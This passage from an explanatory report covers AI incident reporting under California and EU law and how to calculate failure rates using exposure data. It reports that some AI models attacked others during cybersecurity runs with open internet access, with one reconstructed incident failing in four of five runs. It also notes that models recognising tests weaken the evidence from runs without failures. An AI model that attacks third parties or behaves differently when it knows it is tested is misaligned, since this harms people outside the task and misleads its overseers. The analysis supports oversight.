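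These advantages make it much easier to find a fault and to check whether a correction works in situations investigators can recreate. They give less support to a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely, because test recognition, shared faults and hostile users all make a record without failures weaker evidence than it looks.

### Incident reports and exposure

Some incident reporting is now mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Both laws focus on events that have done harm. California's definition includes loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, so an attack that a maintainer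 stopped might not count, although a nuclear regulator would want to hear about such an event.

Neither law explicitly requires exposure data, meaning data on how much use there was for each failure. Public collections of incidents don't supply it either. The OECD's monitor, for example, is based on press reports. Its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of an article about the August report. A rising number of such entries could mean more failures, more use or more journalists writing about AI.

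Even a developer with complete records has to choose the right exposure to divide its incident count by. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or one for every 69 million of the 481 million records in its wide search. The first three incidents involved six of those runs, or one for every 23,500 records in the original search. In the reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, the rate was four in five. The lowest rate mostly reflects records in which the model had no occasion to attack anyone, while the highest describes one model in one unusual situation.

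To give a useful failure rate, Anthropic would have to report, for each model, how many runs combined a cybersecurity task with an open internet connection and how many of those ended without harm. AISI's report comes closer because it gives the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved. The developers already have the logs needed to produce these counts.
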